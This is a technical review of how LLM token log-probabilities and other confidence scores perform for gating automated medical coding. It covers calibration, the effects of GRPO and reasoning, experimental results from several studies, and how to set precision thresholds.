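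Reinforcement learning gives a model no comparable reason to be calibrated. If the reward is 1 for a correct code and 0 for a wrong one, the expected reward in the heart failure example is 0.7q + 0.3(1 − q). This is highest when q = 1, so the best policy is to write the systolic code every time. The usual scoring rules for benchmarks have a similar effect. Most of them give zero both for a wrong answer and for "I don't know", so guessing never scores worse than admitting doubt (*Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, 2026).

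Training can give medical coding models the same incentive. After supervised fine-tuning, Wang, Li and colleagues train their models with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that samples several outputs for each note and makes the better ones more likely. The reward is each note's F1. If a model has written five codes, three of them correct, and the reference list also has five codes, its F1 is 0.60. Adding a sixth code with only a 40 percent chance of being right raises the expected F1 to 0.62. A model trained to maximise this reward should therefore write that code with a probability approaching 1. Wang, Li and colleagues also penalise the model for moving too far from a reference version of itself. This penalty should limit the effect, but it does not reward accurate probabilities.

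*Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) tracked the confidence of Qwen3-8B, an open-weight model, during GRPO training on mathematics. The model's average confidence rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98. Its accuracy also improved, but the study's measure of calibration error rose from 0.312 to 0.362.

Yaldiz, Spiliopoulou and colleagues (2026), in *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs*, compared supervised fine-tuning with GRPO directly. They trained Qwen3 models on 500 examples of either common-sense questions or content moderation, then tested them on those tasks and on two related datasets. Their measure was expected calibration error, which groups answers by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy. The results for the 8-billion-parameter model, in percentage points, were:

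| Test data | Before training | Supervised fine-tuning | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA | 16.78 | 5.96 | 14.80 |
| OpenBookQA (not used in training) | 7.22 | 4.29 | 4.88 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 17.33 | 3.91 | 10.68 |
| XSTest (not used in training) | 15.45 | 6.84 | 13.54 |

Across all the models and datasets, GRPO gave about 3 percent better accuracy than supervised fine-tuning, but its confidence scores stayed bunched near 1. In this case GRPO preserved existing overconfidence. The GRPO models also reasoned before answering and the supervised ones did not, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the training method from the effect of reasoning.

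Supervised fine-tuning can also make a model overconfident. A model that sees the same records many times can memorise them and learn to give their codes probabilities close to 1. It can then be just as confident on new records, where it is less accurate. Developers can easily miss this. Cheng and colleagues, for example, train for up to six passes through the data and keep the version with the best micro-F1 on validation records. This is a sensible way to choose an accurate model, but it doesn't test the probabilities.

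Tang and Chen found poor calibration in a medical model after ordinary fine-tuning. They trained the model to write its answers about medical images as text, scored each possible answer by its summed log-probability, and rescaled the scores to add up to 1. The calibration error was 0.26 for classifying images and 0.30 for identifying findings on chest X-rays. A second version, with a component that scored the options directly, had errors of 0.08 and 0.01. The second version also received more training signal from each image, so the output format may not explain the whole difference. In image classification, the first version was overconfident, but its confidence separated right answers from wrong ones about as well as the second version's did.

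### Reasoning before the code

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, which changes what the probability of the code means. The model computes that probability given the note and its own reasoning. To get the probability given the note alone, it would be necessary to sum over every reasoning text r that the model might have written:

P(c|x) = Σ p(r|x) p(c|x, r), over all reasoning texts r

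Suppose a note leaves the type of heart failure unclear, and the model's reasoning concludes that it is systolic 60 percent of the time and diastolic 40 percent of the time. The model then writes the matching code with a probability of 0.99. The overall probability of the systolic code is 0.6 × 0.99 + 0.4 × 0.01, or about 0.60, but a program that reads only the code's tokens will report 0.99 for whichever code matches the reasoning. Including the reasoning tokens would not help, because the product of the probabilities of several hundred words mostly reflects how the model phrased its argument.

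Yaldiz and colleagues drew 64 reasoned answers to each question from three Qwen3 models. The token that gave the decision had a probability above 0.99 in 94.6 to 99.9 percent of answers, depending on the model and dataset, whether or not the decision was correct. When they replaced the model's reasoning with text from a different question that had led to the opposite answer, the decision flipped in 92 to 100 percent of cases, again with a probability close to 1. The decision token mainly reflects the conclusion of the reasoning before it.

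Reasoning can also worsen the ranking of answers, which matters more for a threshold. Welch, Konuk and Smith (2026) tested this in *The Cost of Reasoning* on models that answer questions about images. They used the prediction rejection ratio, which is 1 when right answers are perfectly ranked above wrong ones and 0 when the ranking is random. On visual mathematics problems, reasoning raised the accuracy of Qwen3-VL-8B from 63.6 to 70.4 percent but lowered the ratio for its sequence probability from 0.432 to 0.219.

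A second experiment suggests that the cause is mention of the answer in the reasoning. Welch and colleagues took 3,900 reasoned answers to general questions about images, masked every mention of the final answer in the reasoning, and recomputed the probability of the unchanged answer. The ratio rose from 0.141 to 0.475, close to the 0.498 that the model achieved without reasoning. Masking the same number of random tokens raised it only to 0.210. Longer reasoning went with lower confidence, so length was not the cause.

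Models often settle on an answer well before they finish reasoning. *Stop When Reasoning Converges* (2026) collected trial answers from five models during their reasoning and found that 41 to 52 percent of reasoning tokens came after the trial answer first matched the final one. A medical coding model that reasons this way may have repeated the diagnosis several times before it writes the code.

Asking the model to state its confidence in words does not reliably avoid the problem. *Reasoning about Uncertainty* (2025) examined questions that models got wrong at every level of reasoning effort. On these questions, calibration error rose by 7 percentage points for o3-mini and 2 for a Claude model between the lowest and highest effort levels.

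A user can estimate a code's total probability across reasoning texts by running the model several times and counting how often the code appears. This estimate may still be poorly calibrated. When Nakkiran and colleagues let pre-trained models reason about school mathematics, the models were underconfident, because the most common answer was almost always right but often made up only a modest share of the samples.

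### Rare codes and their common neighbours

Supervised fine-tuning teaches a model how common each code is, which Wang, Li and colleagues call an "empirical code prior". This prior is useful, but it can hide errors on rare codes. Suppose 100 notes describe diabetes in nearly the same words. In 98 of them the correct code is type 2 diabetes, and in the other two a single detail points to a rare genetic form. A model that misses the detail gives type 2 a probability of 0.98 in all 100 notes, including the two where it is wrong.

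Suppose a model assigns a common code to 100 records, each with a probability of 0.98, and the code is right for 98 of them. The model is perfectly calibrated over the whole group, but its score is too high on the two records that need a rare code. No threshold can separate these two errors from the 98 correct codes because all 100 have the same score. A user who checks calibration only on the full set of records will not see the problem.

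Accuracy can depend heavily on how common a term is. Seedat, Tozzi and colleagues (2024), in *Unlocking Historical Clinical Trial Data with ALIGN*, used language models to assign medicines from clinical trials to a standard drug classification. At the most detailed level they tested, accuracy was 72 to 73 percent overall but 86 to 89 percent for the common medicines that made up 80 percent of occurrences. They suggest that the models had read little about the uncommon medicines. Some of these, such as the traditional Japanese medicine Epikajutsuto, also fitted no existing category.

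Language models may be overconfident when choosing between valid medical codes partly because they represent the codes poorly. *Large Language Models as Medical Codes Selectors* (2025), which tested 33 models on choosing primary care codes from a list of search results, suggests this explanation but did not test it. It cites earlier evidence that language models represent medical codes too crudely to tell real ones from invented ones.

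Catch-all codes are a special case of the common neighbour. I50.9, for unspecified heart failure, is compatible with almost any note about heart failure. Coders use it when the note lacks detail, but also when they miss a detail that is there. A model trained on their work may predict quite accurately how often coders write I50.9 and still be too confident that it is the best code. If the reference codes contain the same mistakes, the test will count the model's errors as correct answers. Coutinho and colleagues found frequent errors on codes ending in 9 in Portuguese death certificates, but these include only the errors that the reference codes revealed.

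### Ambiguous notes and unfamiliar ones

A user cannot tell from a low score why the model is uncertain. One note may mention heart failure and add that the heart scan is still pending, so nobody yet knows whether the failure is systolic or diastolic. Another may give the type clearly, but in a local abbreviation that was not in the model's training data. The model might divide its probability equally between the two codes in both cases. A coder would have to ask the doctor about the first note, but an experienced coder could code the second immediately. Researchers call the first kind of uncertainty aleatoric, meaning that it lies in the data, and the second epistemic, meaning that it comes from gaps in what the model has learned.

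This confusion does little harm in automatic acceptance, because both notes go to a person. Unfamiliar notes are more dangerous when they score high. The softmax only compares the options with one another, and the probabilities must add up to 1 even if no option fits. A model can therefore give 0.95 to the least bad code for a condition that was not in its training data. Seedat and colleagues include "None of the above" among the options, so the model can assign probability to it when no code fits.

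Information can also be missing because the system never passed it to the model. Cheng and colleagues limit the input to 8,192 tokens, which some hospital records exceed. If the only mention of the type of heart failure falls beyond a cut-off like this, I50.9 looks like the right code for the remaining text, and the model may score it highly. Training on notes cut at the same length should make the model somewhat less confident, since the reference codes will sometimes contain details missing from the shortened notes, but the model has no way to identify which notes are affected.

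### When the gap is small

The log-probability is easiest to trust when the model writes one short code per record, in a fixed format, without reasoning first. Each code then has only one string, there is no order to choose, and every token in the score is part of the choice of code. The code can span several tokens, as long as it has exactly one permitted spelling and the model has learned to use it.

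Using one token per decision also makes it easy to compare the probabilities of the alternatives. *Koa-decision* (2026) gives every label its own token and applies the softmax to those tokens alone, so a single pass produces a probability for every label. Seedat and colleagues get a similar result without any training. They collect candidate codes, present them as a multiple-choice question and restrict the model to the option letters. They chose this design because language models tend to be better calibrated on single tokens than on whole sequences. The probabilities compare only the codes on the list, so the method depends on the earlier search having found the right one.

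Fine-tuning on similar records with cross-entropy loss then gives the probabilities a reasonable chance of matching the observed frequencies, if the developers stop before the model over-fits. It does not solve the problem of rare codes or missing information in the note. Coding the underlying cause of death can meet most of these conditions, because each certificate has exactly one answer, but a general-purpose model that reasons about a hospital stay and then lists a dozen codes meets almost none.

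## What experiments show about log-probability as a confidence score

Most experiments on token probabilities as confidence scores concern tasks other than medical coding. The closest evidence comes from open-ended diagnosis, medical images, ICD classifiers and tumour coding. Experiments on computer programs are also useful, because one wrong token can make a program incorrect, as it can a medical code.

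### Measuring a confidence score

Researchers usually calculate expected calibration error (ECE), the average gap between confidence and accuracy described earlier, over ten bins of outputs with similar confidence:

ECE = Σ_b (n_b / n) × |accuracy(b) − confidence(b)|

Here n_b is the number of outputs in bin b and n is the total. In the earlier example, the ten predictions have scores from 0.90 to 0.99, so all ten fall into one bin and the ECE is 0.945 − 0.70 = 0.245. This is a poor ECE, even though the scores rank the predictions perfectly.

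ECE matters when users read the score as a probability. It matters much less when they set the threshold using records with known codes, because then only the ranking of the outputs counts. AUC-ROC measures that ranking, but it gives equal weight to every pair of a correct and an incorrect code. An office that needs 99 percent precision is mostly concerned with incorrect codes near the top of the ranking.

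Suppose a model writes 1,000 codes, and 800 are right. Score A ranks 20 wrong codes first, then all 800 right codes, then the other 180 wrong ones. Score B ranks 400 right codes first, then the other 600 codes in random order.

| Measure | Score A | Score B |
|---|---|---|
| AUC-ROC | 0.90 | 0.75 |
| Coverage at 99% precision | none | about 41% |
| Area under the risk-coverage curve | 0.116 | 0.078 |

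Score A has a higher AUC-ROC than Score B, but its precision never exceeds 97.6 percent at any threshold. Score B reaches 99 percent precision on two fifths of the codes.

Score B has the better (lower) area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC), which is the average error rate among the accepted codes as coverage goes from 0 to 100 percent. Score A's AURC is higher because a wrong code at the top of the ranking raises the error rate at every level of coverage. But AURC also depends on the model's accuracy. A score that ranks at random has an AURC equal to the overall error rate, so a more accurate model can get a lower AURC without ranking its outputs any better.

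The most useful figure for setting a threshold is the coverage at the precision the user needs. Researchers report AUC-ROC more often, so many of the results below show whether a score contains useful information but not whether it could support a precision target of 97 or 99 percent.

### Diagnoses from consultations

In *Towards Reliable Medical LLMs*, Ren, Zhan and colleagues (2026) compared 27 confidence scores on open-ended diagnosis. They used 171 synthetic consultations from the DDXPlus dataset, 231 real doctor-patient dialogues from MediTOD, and 181 written exam cases from MedQA. They gave the models each case at six levels of completeness, from a single exchange or sentence to the full record.

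The scores fall into three families. Token scores use the probabilities of a single answer, agreement scores compare several sampled answers, and stated confidence is what the model reports about its own answer when prompted. For GPT-4.1, a closed model, Ren and colleagues tested only scores that need no token probabilities. The table gives the AUC-ROC of the best score in each family:

| Model and cases | Token score | Agreement | Stated confidence |
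|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1, DDXPlus | 0.593 | 0.652 | 0.670 |
| Llama-3.1, MediTOD | 0.560 | 0.628 | 0.636 |
| Llama-3.1, MedQA | 0.766 | 0.685 | 0.641 |
| GPT-4.1, DDXPlus | – | 0.622 | 0.682 |
| GPT-4.1, MediTOD | – | 0.593 | 0.628 |
| GPT-4.1, MedQA | – | 0.667 | 0.642 |

Token scores performed best of all the families on exam cases and worst on consultations. Token entropy, which measures how widely the model spreads its probability at each step, had an AUC-ROC of 0.766 on the exam cases but 0.501 on the synthetic consultations, about the same as chance (0.5). The table also overstates how well every family would perform in practice, because it reports the best score in each family, chosen after the results were known, while a hospital has to choose its score beforehand.

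The ten token scores did not include the raw sequence log-probability. The one called "maximum sequence probability" is the highest probability of any single token in the answer, so low-probability tokens elsewhere in the answer do not lower it.

Averaging token probabilities can hide uncertainty about a diagnosis. In an incorrect diagnosis of "Anticholinergic Toxicity", the model gave a low probability to the first of five tokens, "Ant", but the rest were highly predictable once it had been generated. The average token probability was 0.754, which made the diagnosis look fairly safe. If the first token had a probability of 0.1, the product of all five would be at most about 0.07, and the sequence log-probability would have flagged the diagnosis.

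Ren and colleagues also calculated the correlation between average confidence and average accuracy as the models saw more of each case. These correlations compare only six pairs of averages, so they can be very high without helping to set a threshold. On the exam cases, GPT-4.1's stated confidence after reasoning had a correlation of 0.987 with accuracy, but its AUC-ROC was only 0.642, which means it was poor at distinguishing wrong diagnoses from correct ones.

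The researchers then used four scores to control simulated consultations. A program questioned a virtual patient until the score passed a fixed threshold, then gave its diagnosis. With average token probability, it stopped after an average of 5.2 utterances and was right in 24 percent of cases. With agreement between samples, it stopped after 18.0 utterances and was right in 30 percent, and with stated confidence, it stopped after 25.0 and was right in 36 percent. Average token probability might have done better with a higher threshold, so the experiment doesn't show whether the score itself was poor or its threshold was too low.

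When the researchers repeated one or two exchanges in different words, adding no new information, stated confidence in the same case varied about three times as much as average token probability. A code could therefore pass or fail a threshold because of how a doctor phrased the note.

The fourth score, a new method called MedConf, had the highest AUC-ROC in all six settings, from 0.672 to 0.796. It retrieves medical literature on the proposed diagnosis, lists the expected symptoms, and checks which the patient has mentioned, denied or not discussed. The improvement suggests that the model's output probabilities do not always reflect a lack of essential information in the record.

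### ICD codes, medical images and tumour codes

*Uncertainty-aware abstention in medical diagnosis based on medical texts* (Vazhentsev, Sviridov and colleagues, 2025) used real ICD codes, but with classifiers rather than generative models. A classifier's probability for a code resembles the probability a generative model assigns to a code it writes as a single token, so the results are a useful guide to that simplest case.

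One experiment on the 50 most common ICD-10 codes in MIMIC-IV rejected the least certain records and measured micro-F1 on the rest. The results are on a scale where 0 means no better than rejecting records at random and 1 means rejecting them with full knowledge of the errors. The ordinary class probability scored 0.25. The best methods scored 0.34 by combining class probability with a measure of how unusual the record was relative to the training data. This kind of measure can detect unfamiliar notes, which class probabilities alone often miss.

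Even with the best method, rejecting half of the records raised micro-F1 by no more than about 0.05. Rejecting a whole record can discard nine correct codes to remove one wrong one. Rejecting individual codes raised F1 more at first, but F1 fell once the shared threshold began to remove too many correct codes.

Running a classifier several times did not reliably help. Monte Carlo dropout switches off random parts of the network on each run and measures how much the output changes. On the ICD-10 codes it did worse than random rejection. On a private set of outpatient visits with one diagnosis each, its best version scored 0.44, ahead of 0.40 for the class probability but behind 0.47 for the best combined method.

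Tang and Chen directly tested summed log-probability in generative models, using medical images. They first tried asking their fine-tuned model for its confidence in the prompt, but none of its 726 replies contained a usable value. Asking for the answer on one line and the confidence on the next failed in all 20 trials. Before fine-tuning, the model gave a confidence in 8 of 20 replies, but every value was zero.

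They therefore used the summed log-probabilities described earlier instead, which were poorly calibrated but still useful for ranking the answers. The next table compares them with the version that had a separately trained component. A random ranking would give an AURC equal to the error rate.

| Task | Summed log-probability: error rate | AURC | Trained component: error rate | AURC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
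| Classifying images | 0.450 | 0.202 | 0.360 | 0.135 |
| Measuring heart function and grading retinas | 0.535 | 0.227 | 0.520 | 0.228 |
| Finding abnormalities on chest X-rays | 0.483 | 0.247 | 0.065 | 0.013 |

The summed log-probability roughly halved the average risk in all three tasks. In the measurement and grading task, it did as well as the trained component without needing any training. The very large difference on chest X-rays is mostly due to the generative model's low accuracy. Tang and Chen had fine-tuned the model to write a list of findings, but to score each finding they had to ask it a separate yes-or-no question, and it got almost half of those questions wrong.

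In a fourth task, counting blood cells, the generative model wrote exactly the right count for 13.5 percent of 126 images, but the candidate count with the highest summed log-probability was never right. Tang and Chen did not establish the cause, but they warn that the text they scored may differ from what the model would have written. For instance, they put a space before each candidate, which can change its tokens. A medical coding system can avoid this mismatch by recording the probabilities of the tokens as the model writes them.

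Stated confidence did better on tumour codes. Nascimento, Tedardi and colleagues (2026), in *Hybrid Lexical–Semantic AI Architecture for Automated Cancer Registry Coding*, coded diagnoses from a registry of animal cancers in São Paulo. A program found the 30 entries most similar to the diagnosis in a list of 971, and Claude Haiku 4.5 chose one and labelled its confidence high, medium or low. On 190 records with reference codes, the results were:

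| Stated confidence | Records | Correct codes | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 152 | 145 | 95.4% |
| Medium | 25 | 18 | 72.0% |
| Low | 13 | no code given | – |

Accepting only the high-confidence codes would give 95.4 percent precision at 80 percent coverage. Accepting every code would give 92.1 percent precision at 93 percent coverage, so most of the precision comes from the coder's accuracy. Half of the 14 wrong codes were labeled "high", and the AUC-ROC implied by these counts is only 0.69. With three labels, the user also cannot set a threshold stricter than "high".

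A version that gave the model only ten candidates had a higher AUC-ROC, about 0.80, but lower precision on high-confidence codes, 92.7 percent. Its confidence labels separated right codes from wrong ones more clearly, but it produced more wrong codes. A user who chose between the two systems by AUC-ROC would pick the one with more mistakes among its accepted codes.

Nascimento and colleagues also tested 21 diagnoses, such as "tumour" and "neoplasia", that were too vague to code. With 30 candidates, the model still assigned codes to 13 of the 21. A registry would need to detect such records separately, for example by checking that the diagnosis names a type of tumour.

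### Programs and the weakest token

When a model revises a program, most of its output copies the original code and a few tokens contain the change. *Fine-grained Approaches for Confidence Calibration of LLMs in Automated Code Revision* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether those tokens give a better confidence score than the whole sequence. The study ran 14 open-weight models on 777 bug repairs, 1,041 security repairs and 900 changes requested by human reviewers.

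They measured ranking with Kendall's τ, which is 0 when a score is unrelated to correctness and rises as right answers move above wrong ones. On bug repairs, which counted as correct only if they exactly matched the reference, the lowest token probability had a τ of 0.26 to 0.45, depending on the model. The geometric mean and the average of the token probabilities had a τ of 0.13 to 0.39. For a model that is right a third of the time, the first range corresponds to an AUC-ROC of about 0.70 to 0.84, and the second to about 0.60 to 0.79. The lowest token probability also ranked security repairs best, though less clearly.

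The result reversed on changes requested by reviewers, where the sequence averages reached 0.32 to 0.49 and the weakest token and two related scores reached 0.25 to 0.48. Lin, Liu and colleagues attribute this to the number of acceptable solutions. A security warning may require one particular setting, whereas a reviewer's comment may allow several good edits. A token can then have a low probability only because the model could have written something equally good instead.

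The weakest token's probability always put more distance between the score distributions of right and wrong answers than the averages did. On bug repairs the distance was 0.13 to 0.26, against 0.01 to 0.03 for the averages in most models. But a larger distance does not necessarily make a better threshold. Raising every geometric mean to the tenth power would also spread the scores out, yet raising the threshold to the same power would accept exactly the same outputs. The distance does matter for recalibration, which often turned the averages into almost the same probability for every output.

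The definition of a correct answer can matter as much as the choice of score. Llama-3.1-70B matched the reference security repair exactly in 9.7 percent of cases, but 72.9 percent of its repairs passed an automatic security check. When the researchers judged correctness by that check, the weakest token's τ fell to between 0.00 and 0.18. Medical coding has a similar problem when a reference code is wrong or two codes are defensible.

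Bouchard and colleagues compared a wider range of scores on Python, Java and SQL, a language for querying databases. Their tests covered five commercial models and 1,711 problems. For the agreement score they sampled ten further programs for each problem, and another model judged whether each would behave the same as the original. For self-checking, they asked the model whether its own answer was correct and took the probability of the word "True". The table gives the range of AUC-ROC across the five models:

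| Score | Python | Java | SQL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length-normalised probability | 0.58–0.76 | 0.55–0.64 | 0.53–0.68 |
| Weakest token | 0.71–0.78 | 0.60–0.71 | 0.60–0.68 |
| Agreement between samples | 0.83–0.87 | 0.62–0.69 | 0.66–0.78 |
| Stated confidence | 0.60–0.80 | 0.55–0.62 | 0.54–0.74 |
| Self-check | 0.75–0.83 | 0.53–0.69 | 0.65–0.82 |

Agreement between several answers, or one of two variants of it, gave the best result in 11 of the 15 combinations of model and language. The probability of the least likely token was a better score than the length-normalised probability, also in 11 combinations, including all five on Java. Among scores that need only one answer, the best was usually the spread of probability at the least certain position.

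Length-normalised probability was nearly useless on SQL for two of the Gemini models, scoring 0.53 and 0.55. Bouchard and colleagues suggest that SQL's rigid syntax may produce high token probabilities whether or not the query is right. Medical codes are even more rigid, which is another reason to prefer the sum of log-probabilities to their average.

The agreement score depended heavily on the method for comparing programs. A model built to compare the meanings of sentences put almost all the programs into one group, and AUC-ROC on Python was then 0.50 to 0.53, with one exception. Medical coding avoids this difficulty because a simple program can check whether two codes are identical. A general measure of text similarity would work poorly, since I50.21 and I50.31 look almost the same.

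In 2024, Spiess and colleagues used average token probability as a standard score for generated programs, and Lin, Trivedi and Sun proposed weighting tokens by the model's attention. In 2026, Lin, Liu and colleagues tried a different attention-based weighting. It performed much like averaging the probabilities of the least probable tokens, and using only the lowest token probability usually did better than either.

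### The case for the simplest score

The success of agreement scores on programs might suggest that sampling is always better than reading one log-probability. There is a good theoretical reason to doubt this for medical codes. If a code is simply right or wrong, and the model's probabilities are accurate, the expected error from choosing code c is

1 − P(c|x)

The best choice is the most probable code, and the risk of accepting it depends only on that code's probability, not on how the model divides the rest among other codes.

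Entropy, which several agreement scores use, depends on how the model divides the remaining probability among the other codes. Suppose a model gives one record's best code a probability of 0.55 and a single alternative 0.45. For another record, the best code has 0.60 and forty alternatives have 0.01 each. The entropies are 0.69 and 2.15, so an entropy threshold would accept the first record before the second, even though the second record's best code is more likely to be right.

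Sampling also gives only a rough estimate of a probability that the model may already provide. If an office accepts a code only when ten out of ten samples agree, a code with a probability of 0.99 passes 90 percent of the time, and one with a probability of 0.90 still passes 35 percent of the time. Ten samples are therefore too few to distinguish a 1 percent risk from a 10 percent risk on a single record, but the log-probability distinguishes them without extra runs.

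This argument holds only if each medical code can be written as just one string and the model outputs it without reasoning first. Otherwise, sampling captures information that the log-probability of a single output leaves out, which may justify the extra computation. The same program can be written in many ways, which helps to explain why agreement between samples worked so well for programs.

The argument also depends on the model's probabilities being accurate, and sampling does not change that. Ren and colleagues describe a patient with only a fever, for whom a model might answer "flu" in nearly every sample because flu is common. The samples would agree even though the record fits several diseases. Similarly, a model that misses the detail indicating a rare code will miss it in most samples.

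### When marking depends on length

A comparison between confidence scores can be misleading if the marking method treats long and short answers differently. Suppose a model writes 100 short answers and 100 long ones, and 70 of each are right. An automatic marker accepts all the correct short answers but rejects 20 of the correct long ones because they contain extra detail. A confidence score that simply ranks short answers above long ones would then have an AUC-ROC of 0.60, although short and long answers are equally likely to be right.

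Raw log-probability usually falls as answers get longer, so a marker that favours short answers would make it look better than it is, and one that favours long answers would make it look worse. Favouring short answers can also inflate agreement scores, because short answers are more likely to match one another. Small differences between scores on free-text diagnosis therefore deserve less weight than differences on tasks with an exact test.

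Exact comparison with a reference code, as in the tumour study, removes this source of error. If the model writes code titles, length can still legitimately affect the results, because longer titles often describe more specific conditions, which may be harder to code. A user can check the effect of length by calculating AUC-ROC separately for titles of similar length. If the raw log-probability ranks outputs well only when short and long titles are mixed, it is mainly measuring length.

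### What carries over to short medical codes

The danger of averaging applies most clearly to medical coding, especially to long titles and outputs that contain several codes. The advantage of the weakest token over the sum is less certain to apply. If only one token in a code is doubtful, the two scores give almost the same ranking. If several are doubtful, only the sum accounts for all of them, so it is the better starting point for a short code in a fixed format. The weakest token is worth testing too because it takes no extra work.

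The large gains from sampling on Python programs probably do not apply to a model that writes one medical code directly, but they are more relevant to a model that reasons first. Bouchard and colleagues got most of the benefit of ten samples with five, but reaching 99 percent precision may require many more, for the reason given above.

An office should not assume that these AUC-ROC values hold for a model fine-tuned on hundreds of thousands of certificates, because such a model has learned its task far better than a general model guessing a diagnosis from part of a conversation. Many of the models tested are also old. Before choosing a confidence score, the office should compare the candidates on its own coded records, at the precision it needs.

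| Score | What it needs | Extra cost | Where it did well | Where it did badly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence log-probability | Token probabilities | Almost none | Ranking answers about medical images | Counting cells, when researchers scored candidate texts separately |
| Length-normalised or average probability | Token probabilities | Almost none | Program changes requested by reviewers | SQL with two Gemini models; deciding when to end a consultation |
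| Weakest token | Token probabilities | Almost none | Bug and security repairs; most Java programs | Program changes requested by reviewers |
| Spread at the least certain token | Probabilities of several alternatives at each step | Almost none | Usually the best single-answer score on programs | Usually behind agreement on Python and SQL |
| Agreement between samples | Repeated runs and a way to compare answers | Five to ten more answers, plus any comparison calls | Python and SQL programs | Exam cases, where a token score did better |
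| Stated confidence | A prompt | A few more tokens or one more call | Tumour codes; consultations | Java programs; reworded notes; a fine-tuned image model that gave no usable values |
| Self-check | A second prompt and the probability of "True" | One more call | SQL with GPT-4o | Java with two Gemini models |
| Class probability combined with unusualness of the record | A classifier's internal values and its training data | Small | The 50 most common ICD-10 codes | Some small mental-health datasets |

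## Setting the threshold: precision, recall and workload

An office that has chosen a confidence score must still decide the lowest score at which a code can skip review. It needs records that have reference codes and were not used to train the model, along with the model's code and score for each. For each possible threshold, it can then count the codes that would have been accepted and how many of those were wrong.

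### Sweeping the threshold

A program sorts the codes by score, starts with a threshold so strict that it accepts nothing, and lowers the threshold to accept one more code at a time. After each step it records coverage, precision and recall. The table shows seven points from such a sweep for 10,000 invented death certificates, each with one reference code. The model codes 8,100 of them correctly. The last column covers only the codes added since the row above.

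| Threshold | Accepted | Correct | Coverage | Precision | Recall | Correct among newly accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 4,000 | 3,988 | 40% | 99.7% | 39.9% | 99.7% |
| 0.97 | 6,000 | 5,966 | 60% | 99.4% | 59.7% | 98.9% |
| 0.90 | 7,000 | 6,926 | 70% | 98.9% | 69.3% | 96.0% |
| 0.80 | 7,500 | 7,276 | 75% | 97.0% | 72.8% | 70.0% |
| 0.60 | 8,000 | 7,550 | 80% | 94.4% | 75.5% | 54.8% |
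| 0.30 | 9,000 | 7,900 | 90% | 87.8% | 79.0% | 35.0% |
| 0 | 10,000 | 8,100 | 100% | 81.0% | 81.0% | 20.0% |

An office that wants 97 percent precision would set the threshold at 0.80 and send 2,500 certificates to its coders. For 99 percent precision, it would need a threshold between 0.90 and 0.97 and would send them between 3,000 and 4,000 certificates.

Raising the threshold improves precision only if the codes it removes are correct less often than the accepted codes as a whole. Every step in the table meets this condition, but in a real sweep, steps near the top can fail to meet it. Suppose the 12 errors above 0.99 all come from one local abbreviation that the model misreads with near certainty, and that these errors and 288 correct codes score above 0.999. Raising the threshold from 0.99 to 0.999 would then lower precision from 99.7 to 96.0 percent. No threshold can remove such errors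 without also removing thousands of correct codes, so the office would do better to send every certificate with that abbreviation to a coder.

Precision can also rise so slowly with the threshold that a strict target leaves little to automate. Alves and Vermeersch (2026), in *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models*, tested a range of thresholds on 10,705 questions, nearly all of which asked for a phrase from a given passage. Their small open-weight model was right 81 percent of the time, the same as the invented model above. The confidence score was the average log-probability of the tokens in the answer field, and its AUC-ROC was 0.80.

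| Accuracy target | Coverage with average log-probability |
|---|---|
| 90% | 71.8% |
| 95% | 15.4% |
| 97% | 8.4% |

Raising the target from 90 to 95 percent cut the automated work by almost four fifths. These figures imply that about 22 percent of the answers sent for review at the 95 percent target would be wrong, hardly more than the 19 percent in the full set, so reviewers would spend most of their time confirming correct answers. A scorer that Alves and Vermeersch trained on the model's internal values did much better, reaching 62.1 percent coverage at the same target.

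A threshold also needs scores with enough distinct values. The same model's self-reported confidence took only eight different values across all 10,705 answers, and no threshold on them reached 90 percent accuracy.

Lowering the threshold to zero raises recall in the first table to only 81 percent, because the model never generated the other 1,900 reference codes and they therefore have no score. Alves and Vermeersch define recall as the share of the model's correct answers that pass the threshold, which is always 100 percent when the threshold is zero. That definition leaves out the codes the model missed, so anyone comparing two systems should check which definition each report uses.

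Lowering the threshold can recover a code that a classifier missed, but with a generative model this works only if the code appears in the n-best list. The problem is worst when a record needs several codes. If the model writes four of five codes, all correct and with high scores, nobody looks for the fifth, and precision on that record is 100 percent.

### Average and marginal precision

The precision of an accepted set is an average, so it can hide a high error rate among codes scoring just above the threshold. At a threshold of 0.80 in the first table, 97.0 percent of the accepted codes are correct, but 30 percent of the 500 codes scoring between 0.80 and 0.90 are wrong. These 500 codes make up 7 percent of the accepted codes and contain 150 of the 224 errors.

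Marginal precision is the share of correct codes among those that a small change in the threshold adds or removes. For this step it is

(7,276 − 6,926) / (7,500 − 7,000) = 0.70

The average falls much more slowly than the marginal figure because the 500 new codes join 7,000 that are 98.9 percent right. With a fixed target for the average, the office can therefore end up accepting worse codes as the model improves. If the first 7,000 codes contained only 7 errors instead of 74, the office could add 500 codes with 218 errors and still report 97 percent.

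The average is the right figure for estimating how many errors a published table contains. Marginal precision is more useful for choosing the threshold, because moving the threshold affects only the codes with scores near it. To estimate marginal precision, the office needs a band of scores wide enough to contain a few hundred records, and even then the estimate is rough.

Many studies of automated coding choose the threshold with the highest micro-F1. In the first table this is 0.60, where F1 is 0.84. That threshold accepts 450 wrong codes, some of them from a group in which little more than half the codes are correct. Each extra correct code accepted raises F1, but a person would have coded that record if it had been deferred, so the micro-F1 threshold is usually too low for automatic acceptance.

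### What a review and an error cost

If the office can put a cost on a review and on an error, it can calculate the threshold directly. Let r be the cost of having a coder check one record, e the cost of a wrong code that nobody catches, and p the probability that the model's code is right. Accepting the code costs (1 − p)e on average, and sending it to a reliable coder costs r. The office should therefore accept when (1 − p)e is less than r, or

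p > 1 − r/e

Statisticians know this as Chow's rule, after a 1970 paper. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) presents the rule with the cost of an error set to 1, so a review cost of 0.2 gives a threshold of 0.8. It also notes that how far a probability is above the threshold does not matter. Codes with probabilities of 0.88 and 0.96 get the same treatment, so the score only has to be accurate enough to put each code on the correct side of the threshold.

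Suppose a review costs $5 and an uncaught error $100. The rule gives a threshold of 1 − 5/100 = 0.95. In the first table, the codes that score between 0.90 and 0.97 are right 96 percent of the time, so the office should accept them. It should review the next group, which is right only 70 percent of the time. The totals confirm this:

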